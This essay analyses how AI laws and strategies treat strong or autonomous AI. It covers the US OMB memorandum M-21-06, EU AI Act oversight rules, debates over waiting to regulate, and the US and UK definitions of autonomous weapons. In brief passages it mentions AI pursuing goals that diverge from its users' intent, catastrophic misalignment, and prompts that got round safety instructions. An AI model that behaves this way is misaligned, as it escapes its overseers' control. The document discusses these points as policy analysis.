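# Strong or autonomous AI as a regulatory boundary: why policy texts leave it out, and when it would need rules of its own

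## What "strong", "autonomous" and "under human control" mean in law and policy

Governments have written most of their laws and strategies on artificial intelligence (AI) for software that people direct and can correct, such as tools that rank job applicants, read medical scans or draft letters. Many of these texts treat "strong" or "fully autonomous" AI separately. Some exclude it in their scope clause, the part of a law or policy that sets out which systems it covers, while others ban it or leave it to a later law. Companies now sell AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools or machines. Whether such an exclusion, ban or deferral applies to an agent depends on what "strong" and "autonomous" mean. The two words describe different properties, but policy texts often treat them as the same.

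### Capability and autonomy

Weak, or narrow, AI is designed for a specific task or domain, and policy texts usually have this kind in mind when they set rules. Strong, or general, AI could do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person or better, and some texts also include consciousness or the ability to improve itself in the definition. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Policy writers have mostly dropped the question of minds and use the label to mean breadth of ability.

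The label "strong" has no test attached to it. The legal scholar Paul Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that nobody has a workable definition of intelligence even for humans, so a rule based on human-like intelligence leaves a judge with a philosophical question. He is more favorable to using human ability as a minimum ("at least as good as a person"), because a minimum also covers systems that surpass people.

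Autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and acts without a person approving, watching or being able to correct it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, which is how well it performs on tests.

Capability and autonomy can differ widely in the same system. A household thermostat can do little more than compare two numbers, yet it switches the boiler on and off all night without anyone's approval. A good chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else. Depending on how it is set up, it may only suggest moves to an analyst or make them itself on a playing site. A chatbot that only advises has a wider range than either, from tax law to plumbing, but it relies on a person to act on its answers.

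If that chatbot's language model is connected to a web browser and a company payment card, and told to keep the office in paper and toner for under €300 a month, it acts with much greater autonomy but is no more capable. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, proposes defining agentic AI as a system that plans and carries out multi-step actions with "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", and the connected model fits this definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) draw the same distinction in a simpler case. Software that proposes a candidate for a job produces a recommendation if a person will evaluate the proposal, but a decision if the employer applies it automatically.

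The thermostat also shows that autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, because a system can have a lot of autonomy over something trivial and harm nobody.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. It sketches how a developer could build one example agent at five levels of autonomy, defined by the role left to the user. The model's capability and the user's request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) stay the same at every level. This thought experiment is enough to show that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, but it leaves open whether they will.

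In practice, capability and autonomy tend to rise together, because people hand more work to systems that do it well. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues, in a 2023 scheme for classifying progress towards general AI, expected autonomy to increase with capability, and that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A company that wants to govern its own agents has reason to track capability and permitted autonomy separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework written for use inside a large enterprise, gives one score for what an agent can do and another for how much the organisation allows it to do alone, with the first informing the second but not determining it.

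Legislators have not always separated capability from autonomy so carefully. The first statutory definition of AI in US federal law, in a 2018 defence act, has five parts, and a system has to meet only one of them. One part covers systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", which combines a condition about capability with one about autonomy. A thermostat doesn't meet the first condition and an advisory chatbot doesn't meet the second, though other parts of the definition would cover the chatbot. Congress dropped the words about oversight when it wrote a government-wide definition two years later, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI.

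### Where the person stands

Human control means that a person has real power to approve, change, stop or reverse what a system does. Policy debates usually place that person in one of three positions, which the example of the purchasing agent can illustrate.

A person is in the loop if they approve each act. For example, the agent fills a basket, shows it to the office manager and waits for a click before ordering. A person is on the loop if they watch the agent and can intervene. Here the agent places its own orders, and the manager sees them appear in a log and can cancel them or switch the agent off. A person is out of the loop if they are absent while the agent acts. For instance, the manager sets the goal in January and doesn't check the card statement until March.

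These positions describe individual acts more than whole systems. The same agent might ask before spending over €100, report smaller purchases in the log and renew a subscription without telling anyone. A law that uses the term "an autonomous system" therefore has to specify which acts count in deciding whether a system is autonomous.

A person's presence does not guarantee control either. Weitzel observes that developers could get round an autonomy requirement by having the software present its recommendation so confidently that the average user approves it without scrutiny. That user would be in the loop only on paper. The EU's AI Act, the most prominent general law on AI, addresses this problem in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design these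 systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable the overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the habit of relying on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

How much oversight counts as "effective" remains unsettled. For Weitzel, it could mean anything from having a person respond to anomalies to slowing the system to the speed at which its supervisor can think. The uncertainty reflects a tradeoff, because closer oversight can make an agent less useful. An office manager who must approve every packet of staples an agent orders, for example, gains little from using it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), note that greater autonomy requires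 less frequent or weaker direction from outside.

Article 14 lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse a system's output separately from the ability to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Stopping a system prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. If the purchasing agent misreads its instructions and the manager shuts it down after the fortieth order, all forty orders still stand. Whether she can reverse them depends on the sellers' return policies and on whether the goods have shipped, not on the AI system's design. Some acts, such as publishing a secret, cannot be reversed at all. Halting can also cause harm, for example if a car stops in the fast lane, which is presumably why the article specifies a safe state.

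A person on the loop always reacts after something has happened, so monitoring gives adequate protection only when the system acts slowly or its acts can be reversed. Of the three positions, only approval beforehand leaves decisions about fast, irreversible acts with a person.

### The definition that most laws share

The most widely copied legal definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Its 2019 text described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and added that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy". In 2023, OECD members approved a revision that replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones and added that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The revised definition ends: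 "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment."

The OECD said it made this last change to remove an ambiguity. Readers might have taken the old wording to describe a single system whose autonomy shifts over time, which the drafters had not intended. The EU kept the older phrase in its AI Act, which defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The reading the OECD wanted to rule out describes the purchasing agent rather well, since its owner can change its level of autonomy by changing a setting.

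Neither wording separates highly autonomous systems from other AI. The AI Act's recitals, its introductory explanatory paragraphs, explain the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the European Commission, this excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. Software that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. The Commission places systems that run with no human involvement at the far end of the range, and the definition covers them on the same terms as the rest.

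Weitzel goes further, arguing that nearly all programs have some autonomy if the word means working towards a goal without instruction at every step. A computer asked to show a picture of a dog, for example, sets over two million pixels that the user never specified. On his reading, the EU definition covers Microsoft Word and the video game *Minecraft*.

The Commission would not go that far. It excludes basic data processing and older problem-solving methods, but on the ground that they don't meet the requirement to infer, rather than for lack of autonomy. The outcome fits oddly with the two scales. A conventional chess program, which searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, falls outside the definition however well it plays, while an e-mail filter that learned from examples to recognise spam falls inside it. Weitzel doubts that "basic data processing" can mark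 a boundary at all, since every computation breaks down into simple steps. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Weitzel's survey gives a sense of how common such wording is. He collected one hundred AI policies that sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies had adopted, and coded the definitions by hand.

| Element in the text | Policies out of 100 |
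|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A particular substrate, usually a machine | 48 |
| AI as a "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Imitating some human attribute | 36 |
| Pursuing objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A specific technique, such as neural networks | 17 |
| No definition at all | 32 |

About four in five of the sixty-eight policies that define AI mention autonomy or decision-making. The sample is not random. It came from news reports, tracking services, law firms' alerts and searches by country, and fifteen of the definitions are American. The figures are also based on wording, and identical wording often comes from a single source. Adams and colleagues traced almost all the legal definitions of AI in their survey to four families, and found that drafters reused whole passages in laws with quite different aims.

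A definition this broad does little harm where the duties depend on something else. Most AI systems in the EU carry no obligations under the AI Act, because its bans and high-risk rules depend largely on what a system is for. Outside the definition, autonomy matters only in the requirement that oversight match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Weitzel advises drafters who want the word to narrow a definition to require "substantial" autonomy, which he admits is still vague, or preferably to name the decision, such as "autonomy over termination" in an employment law.

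### What a text can do with systems beyond its line

A law or policy written for tools can treat stronger or more autonomous systems in five ways.

A law may not mention strong or autonomous AI at all. Whether it covers such a system then depends on its ordinary definition of AI, sometimes with results that nobody chose. Weitzel's best example is the old OECD phrase "human-defined objectives". A system that has begun to pursue its own goals no longer fits that phrase, so the rules stop applying to it once people have lost control of it. He thinks "explicit or implicit objectives" has the same flaw, because he takes an implicit objective to be one that the explicit ones imply. That reading seems too narrow, since the OECD counts the objectives of a system "capable of learning new objectives" as implicit, and the Commission accepts goals that an observer can deduce from a system's behaviour.

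An express exclusion names strong or fully autonomous AI and declares it out of scope, as a US memorandum did in 2020. Developers of such systems then have no obligations under the text containing the exclusion, though contract, liability and criminal law still apply to them. A prohibition instead bars them from building or using such systems at all. It must also define those systems more precisely than an exclusion does, because violations carry penalties.

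A legislature can also reserve the subject for a later law. Until then, the effect may be the same as excluding the subject, but the reservation records that the legislature considers the matter unfinished.

The most demanding choice is a separate regime, a set of rules that applies only to systems beyond the line and has its own trigger, duties and responsible parties. Several countries have built one for self-driving vehicles. The trigger has to be a measurable fact, such as computing power used, a test result or the absence of a human decision, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's degree of autonomy in general.

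There are two rival arguments about which of these treatments to choose. Those who favor waiting argue that lawmakers cannot write sound rules for systems that do not exist yet, because nobody knows how those systems will work or what harm they will do. They would introduce separate rules only once such systems exist and regulators can study them.

According to the argument from early shaping, the first definitions, agencies and procedures make later alternatives harder to adopt, an effect known as path dependence. Lawmakers who write rules only for AI tools are therefore already shaping the rules that autonomous systems will face, even if they don't intend to.

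## The 2020 US memorandum that left strong AI out

In February 2019 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the federal budget and reviews new regulations, to advise agencies on regulating AI. OMB sought public comment on a draft in January 2020 (*Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum*, 2020) and issued the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November. The guidance covers how agencies should use their existing powers over AI built and used outside the federal government, so it places no duties directly on developers.

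### What the draft excluded and the final text dropped

Both versions carry the name of OMB's head, Russell Vought. The "Scope" section of the draft, Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), focused the guidance on "narrow" or "weak" AI, meaning systems that learn from data to do specialised tasks. It excluded "more theoretical applications" of "strong" or "general" AI, which it described as AI that may be sentient or conscious, that works across many domains at least as well as a person, or that can improve its own general cognitive abilities to about human level or beyond.

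In the final version, Vought kept the sentence about narrow AI word for word but removed the "Scope" heading and the sentence about strong AI. The explicit exclusion was therefore only a proposal, which OMB withdrew ten months later without explaining why in the final text.

The deletion makes it less clear whether the guidance applies to a system with human-level ability in many fields. The early 2020 draft clearly excluded such a system. The final text only "focuses on" narrow AI, which is weaker than excluding other kinds, and it also adopts the five-part definition that Congress wrote in 2018, one part of which covers software agents that plan and act to achieve goals. The most natural reading is that OMB wanted agencies to think about specialised tools first and left them free to consider anything else that fits the statutory definition.

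Both versions include a warning close to the concerns people usually raise about stronger systems. In an appendix on rulemaking, OMB warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, its pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from what they originally intended. In the draft, OMB argued that existing approaches to risk remained relevant because delegating to people carries some of the same dangers. In the final version, OMB kept that argument but added that the kind of AI and the way it makes decisions "may present new demands on existing risk frameworks", without saying what those demands might be.

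### Whether it is still in force

M-21-06 gave agencies until 17 May 2021 to submit plans listing their legal powers over AI, the regulatory barriers they had found and the rules they were considering. The Department of Health and Human Services appears to have been the only agency to respond in detail, according to the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Department of Energy's web page *M-21-06* (2021) states that the department "has no information in response".

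The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to comply. GAO recommended that the office publish a list of those agencies. The office disagreed, and by July 2024 GAO had received no news of one. The departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior were still promising to have plans by the end of that year.

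The memorandum still seems to be in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later report with the same main title, lists M-21-06 as one of three guidance documents that GAO examined to establish agencies' current AI requirements. The report also lists the order behind the memorandum, but omits President Biden's much longer AI order of 2023 because President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A new OMB memorandum replaced a Biden-era one in 2025, but both deal with the government's own use of AI, which M-21-06 does not cover. No rescission of M-21-06 has surfaced since. So the United States still has guidance on regulating private AI that focuses on narrow systems, although its only deadline passed more than five years ago.

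### Earlier reasoning: the 2016 report and Germany's strategy

OMB's draft justified leaving out strong AI with one word, "theoretical". *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an Obama-era report published in October 2016 by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), had given a fuller argument. The NSTC is a group of cabinet secretaries and White House officials who coordinate science policy. OMB's draft resembles the report in vocabulary and reasoning but does not cite it, so any influence is undocumented.

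Robotics Law Journal (2016) reprinted the passage that defines general AI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The NSTC's technology committee saw a "broad chasm" between such a system and the narrow AI of the time. It noted that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow methods had made little progress, and it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

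The committee concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". That line appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI. Besides its forecast, the committee argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and fund research on the later ones. If that is right, an error in the forecast would do little harm.

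Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, disagreed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he argued that this underestimate had led to weak recommendations on transparency. The report recommended openness about how federally funded AI systems used by state and local governments reach decisions. Hibbard wanted openness about the purpose and methods of all advanced AI, wherever it was built, because he expected the most intelligent systems to shut ordinary people out of important decisions. This is a fair objection to the claim that the same policies suit both futures. Inspecting AI systems as they come into use may be enough if a government expects only tools, but if it takes Hibbard's prediction seriously, it has reason to find out what developers are building before they release it.

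Germany's government made a similar distinction in the AI strategy it adopted in November 2018. The strategy describes strong AI as systems with intellectual abilities equal to or greater than those of people, and weak AI as the use of mathematics and computer science to solve specific problems. The government says it bases its strategy on weak AI and lists fields such as automated proofs, pattern recognition and robotics.

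Unlike the American draft, the German text is largely a plan for research, funding and the adoption of AI by industry, so its choice of weak AI mainly determines where money and effort go. It also describes self-optimisation as a feature of weak AI, while OMB's draft treated self-improvement as a mark of strong AI. The two can be reconciled, since OMB meant improvement in general abilities, but the whole distinction then depends on the word "general".

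### The case for waiting

The 2016 report and the 2020 memorandum contain most of the case for leaving strong AI to a later law, and parts of it are persuasive. One persuasive argument is that too little was known about strong AI to write good rules for it. The most discussed AI system in 2016 was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go and had improved by playing against itself. An agency writing safety rules for general AI that year would probably have written about reward signals and simulated environments. The general-purpose systems that reached the public six years later were language models, trained mostly to predict text. The rules would have missed nearly all of their early problems, which included invented citations and users who wrote prompts that got around the safety instructions.

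Vought warned agencies against "rigid, design-based regulations" and told them to prefer rules about performance. That distinction also limits the argument from ignorance, which is a strong reason not to prescribe how developers must build a system but a much weaker reason not to require that somebody be able to stop it. A drafter can write the second rule without knowing how the system works.

Existing law is another reason to wait. OMB observed that the "broader legal environment" already applies to AI. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders from a supplier under sanctions, the company is responsible, much as it would be if a clerk had placed the order using a spreadsheet. On this view, regulators should identify an actual gap in the law before they write new rules. OMB accepted that responsibility for decisions made by AI could be unclear in some cases. Such cases are likely to become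 more common as people direct AI less closely, because many legal rules depend on what someone intended, knew or should have foreseen. Existing law is therefore a weaker reason to postpone rules for systems that nobody directs closely than for tools under close direction.

Banning a useful AI application can also cause harm. OMB told agencies to compare an application with whatever people would use without it, and to presume that they should permit one that reduces risk. If a scanning program misses one tumour in twenty but the doctors it would assist miss two, banning it would cause harm that would not appear in any accident report. This argument is weaker for strong AI, since in 2020 there were no beneficial uses of such systems to lose. The main danger was that a loose definition would also cover ordinary software. The American Action Forum's *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation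 of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) favored "soft law", meaning guidance, standards and codes of conduct without the force of law, which makes such mistakes easier to correct.

Finally, officials have limited time, and working on hypothetical machines leaves them less of it for problems such as biased hiring software. This is plausible for a small agency, but the evidence goes against a similar trade-off in public concern. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments do not show whether a legislature can attend to both at once.

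### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so bound up with the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities. By 1970 planners could measure the effects, but millions of people lived in places they could reach only by car.

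Waiting makes sense if the first half of the dilemma, the early lack of knowledge, is a serious problem and the second half, the later difficulty of change, is a mild one. If businesses build themselves around autonomous systems before a legislature acts, the better-informed law will face opposition that did not exist when the subject was theoretical. But early laws can be just as hard to change because of path dependence.

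Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve governments' problem. He recommended that they make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than act early on their best guess. This meant keeping options open, avoiding heavy dependence on a single technology, and watching for errors. His advice is compatible with postponing detailed rules for strong AI, but it is much harder to reconcile with postponing them and not watching for errors in the meantime.

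### "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies to it

The best current argument for waiting addresses the difficulty of change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make it in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge. They claim that even rapid progress in the laboratory reaches the economy slowly, which leaves time to adjust. Their argument therefore does not depend on the 2016 report's forecast that general AI is far away.

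"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and argues that adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous. The paper gives the example of a widely sold program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the developer's own checks, but in hospital use it missed about two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The paper also notes that many people can try chatbots without using them much. Surveys found that around 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but the results implied that it assisted with at most a few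 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI system does not automatically gain power, because people decide what it may access. Audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs can limit a system even if nobody fully understands how it works. They expect most companies to keep such limits because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors, and they look to regulation where the market fails. This prediction looks worse each time a developer loses track of its own agents or a company gives agents access it cannot supervise.

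They call the risk that an AI system turns catastrophically against its makers' intentions "speculative", meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. On that basis, they oppose drastic restrictions for now, such as confining powerful models to a few approved companies. But they want governments to start preparing now by gathering evidence, protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports and building resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

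The best-known reply came in July 2025 from the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" they argued that adoption was already fast, partly because individual workers use chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. They also doubted that slow institutions would hold back AI research itself. This second objection is stronger, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training, even though a hospital may need ten years to change its procedures. Slow diffusion gives society time to respond to harms from widespread use, but little protection against harms that begin inside the developer's own systems.

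Later that year members of the two camps wrote a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exists, and that strong AGI arriving in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when strong AGI will come. This is a problem for a policy of waiting, because both sides now accept that the waiting should stop at some point.

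### The draft's description and the systems of 2026

OMB's draft joined its three descriptions of strong AI with "or", so a system that fit any one of them fell outside the guidance.

Consciousness is the least useful of the three. The draft referred to AI that "may exhibit" it, which, read literally, would exclude a system merely because its consciousness was uncertain. If the words mean that a system must actually be conscious, regulators have no way to check. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators from theories of consciousness that scientists still dispute. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that would satisfy the indicators. Consciousness also has little to do with the dangers that agencies regulate, since a program could empty a bank account without being conscious,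 and being conscious would not necessarily make it harmful.

A single language model of 2026 can write software, summarise a contract, solve hard mathematics problems and explain a blood test, which is surely "a wide variety of cross-domain activities". Whether it does these at human level depends on the person and the task. For its GDPval test, released in September 2025, OpenAI took tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to compare models' work with that of human experts, without knowing which was which. The best model equalled or beat the human work in nearly half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 70% for a newer model of its own that December, and models have improved since. The tasks were self-contained, done on a computer and came with full instructions, so the results are weaker evidence that a model could hold down a job, where much of the work is finding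 out what needs doing.

Still, the draft required a system to do only a wide variety of tasks, not "the full range of cognitive tasks" as in the 2016 report. There is a good argument that the leading models of 2026 are strong AI under the draft's wording. Had OMB kept the exclusion, which was meant for science-fiction systems, companies could have argued that its main guidance on regulating AI did not cover the most widely used AI systems in the country, including the chatbots people use at work.

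The final text avoids that result but still fits general models awkwardly. It describes its focus as "domain-specific or specialized tasks", which general models do not obviously perform. OMB partly avoids this problem by writing about AI *applications*. A bank that uses a general model to screen loan requests is running a specialised application, whatever else the model can do. But an agent that handles a customer's e-mail, travel and investments has no single specialty, and no single agency would naturally claim jurisdiction over it.

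Current AI partly meets the self-improvement criterion. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, which found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini and cut the training time by about 1%. As of 2026, AI companies routinely use their models to write code and run experiments for later ones. People still choose the research priorities, though, and the result is usually a new model rather than changes a system makes to itself. The draft doesn't specify how much of the work the AI must do. If its phrase requires a machine that raises its own general abilities unaided, none exists, but if a company's models and staff count together, the process has begun.

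None of the three descriptions mentions autonomy, so an AI purchasing agent of modest ability would have counted as narrow AI under the draft even if nobody supervised it. If the boundary is meant to identify systems that people can no longer direct or correct, OMB was wrong to base it on ability.

### No test and no lookout

OMB's texts also set no test for whether strong AI had arrived, gave no official the job of judging this, and fixed no date for reviewing the boundary. Agencies were to re-evaluate their risk assessments "at appropriate intervals", but their plans to OMB had to cover only legal powers, collections of information, regulatory barriers, priority uses and planned rules, not whether AI was becoming more general or more independent. ChatGPT made general-purpose models familiar to the public in November 2022, two years after the memorandum, but the memorandum did not require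 anyone to reconsider its focus on narrow AI.

The 2016 report had been more careful on this point. It recommended that an NSTC subcommittee monitor progress in AI, keep a list of milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also said companies should tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. The subcommittee still existed in 2025, when GAO listed its work, including coordinating the government's use of AI and reporting each year on the state of unclassified AI applications across federal agencies. The list does not mention tracking milestones towards general AI.

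The practical effect of this omission is hard to judge. M-21-06 took no powers away from agencies, and any of them could still have regulated general-purpose systems under its own statutes if it could show that the benefits justified the costs. Most agencies barely responded to the memorandum, so they might have ignored a better boundary too. The omission does more to weaken the argument for waiting, because nothing triggers the promised rules unless someone has to decide when strong AI has arrived.

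Later US laws and bills use measurable triggers such as computing power. OMB could hardly have written a good trigger in 2020, because tests like GDPval did not exist and any benchmark it chose would probably have been obsolete within a few years. But it could have named an agency to report every year on whether the focus on narrow AI still fitted the systems in use, which would not have required a forecast.

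## Autonomous weapons: a decade of debate over systems said not to exist yet

When White House officials called strong AI "theoretical" in 2020, defence ministries had been saying much the same about autonomous weapons for years. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, which find and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Some governments have argued that these weapons don't exist yet, or that nobody understands them well enough to write a treaty. Armies kept developing and using new weapons during the talks, so the talks are a long test of the argument for waiting to regulate. Whether autonomous weapons arrived in that time depends heavily on the definition.

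### The American and British definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that replaced one from 2012, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" before "operator". This changes nothing in practice, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

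The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a guide for commanders and planners, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system combines this understanding with what it senses around it, and chooses a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control".

| | US directive, 2023 | UK doctrine, 2017 |
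|---|---|---|
| What the system must do | Select and engage targets | Understand higher-level intent, perceive its environment and choose among alternatives |
| Where the person stands | Need not act after activation, but may be able to override | May be present, but the system does not depend on them |
| Predictability | Not part of the definition | Overall activity is predictable, but individual actions may not be |
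| Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Automated |

The American verbs, "select" and "engage", describe events, so someone with access to a weapon's software and records could establish whether a person or the machine picked the target. The British verb, "understand", describes a mental ability without providing a test for it, the same problem Weitzel found in definitions based on human-like intelligence. The Congressional Research Service (2024) observes that the US definitions rest on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. The British definition requires both independence from people and a high level of capability.

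Because of this extra condition, the two definitions classify Phalanx, which entered service in the 1980s, differently. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving the shot. Under the US definition it is an autonomous weapon, which the directive calls "operator-supervised" because the crew can stop it. The British ministry classed it as "automated" because it follows predefined rules and its output is predictable to anyone who knows them.

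Almost any weapon's software follows some kind of rules. In a 2011 note that the 2017 guide replaced, the ministry said that even a system with very complex rules counts as automated unless it has human levels of situational understanding. So practically no weapon met its definition of autonomous. The ministry could then state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that such systems were "not likely to be" in existence "for many years, if at all". It added that commanders and politicians were unlikely to want them.

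Language models have made the British definition slightly easier to meet. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Scale AI describes a future of "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside commanders. If "understanding" intent only means acting sensibly on a broad instruction, a planning agent that needed no approval might meet the definition, but a missile that hunts tanks by itself, following fixed rules, still would not.

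The US definition covers existing weapons, but the directive doesn't ban them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Exemptions from this review include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

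The directive also exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which it defines as "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The wording leaves unclear whether the drones may search the area for each tank.

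A definition based on what a weapon "can" do may also classify it differently from one based on what it is "intended" to do. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to complete a whole mission with an operator only watching, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The same drone can therefore fall inside or outside a definition depending on its owner's instructions, like the purchasing agent whose owner changes a setting.

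### The House of Lords and the government's answers

In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI called the ministry's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It thought the mismatch limited Britain's part in international debates and made a common definition harder to reach. It asked the government to convene military and AI experts and adopt a definition similar to other countries' within eight months. In June the government replied that the ministry had no plans to change the definition.

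The ministry later withdrew the 2017 guide, and its web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* lists *UK Air Power* as the replacement. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Tom Watts told a second Lords committee in April 2023 that the reference to higher-level intent had set a "very high (and possibly unattainable)" technical bar, and he recommended aligning with the American wording. He also noted that *UK Air Power* repeated the statement that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop them, and he asked the ministry to clarify it. The army had ordered Switchblade 300 drones. Their operators must approve each strike, but the manufacturer claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists".

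This second committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported in December 2023. By then the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee proposed one close to the American text, with a separate category for "partially" autonomous systems. The government declined to adopt it in February 2024. Officials had argued that a narrow definition could quickly go out of date and hinder international discussions.

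That concern is reasonable for a government during a negotiation. But without a definition, which the government refuses to give, Parliament cannot check a promise not to develop autonomous weapons, because nobody outside the ministry knows what the promise covers.

### What recent wars show

Weapons that choose their own targets existed before the debate about them. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security. But a radar can be identified by its signal. Telling a soldier from a farmer, or a tank from a tractor, is much harder, and most fears about autonomous weapons concern those judgments.

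Watts cites a March 2021 report on the war in Libya, in which a UN panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The report did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person without an operator's decision, though news coverage often treated the incident as the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drones worked autonomously.

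The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to want autonomous weapons. Electronic jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could prioritise targets and adjust their flight after losing the signal. The drones probably still count as semi-autonomous, because people had chosen the groups of targets.

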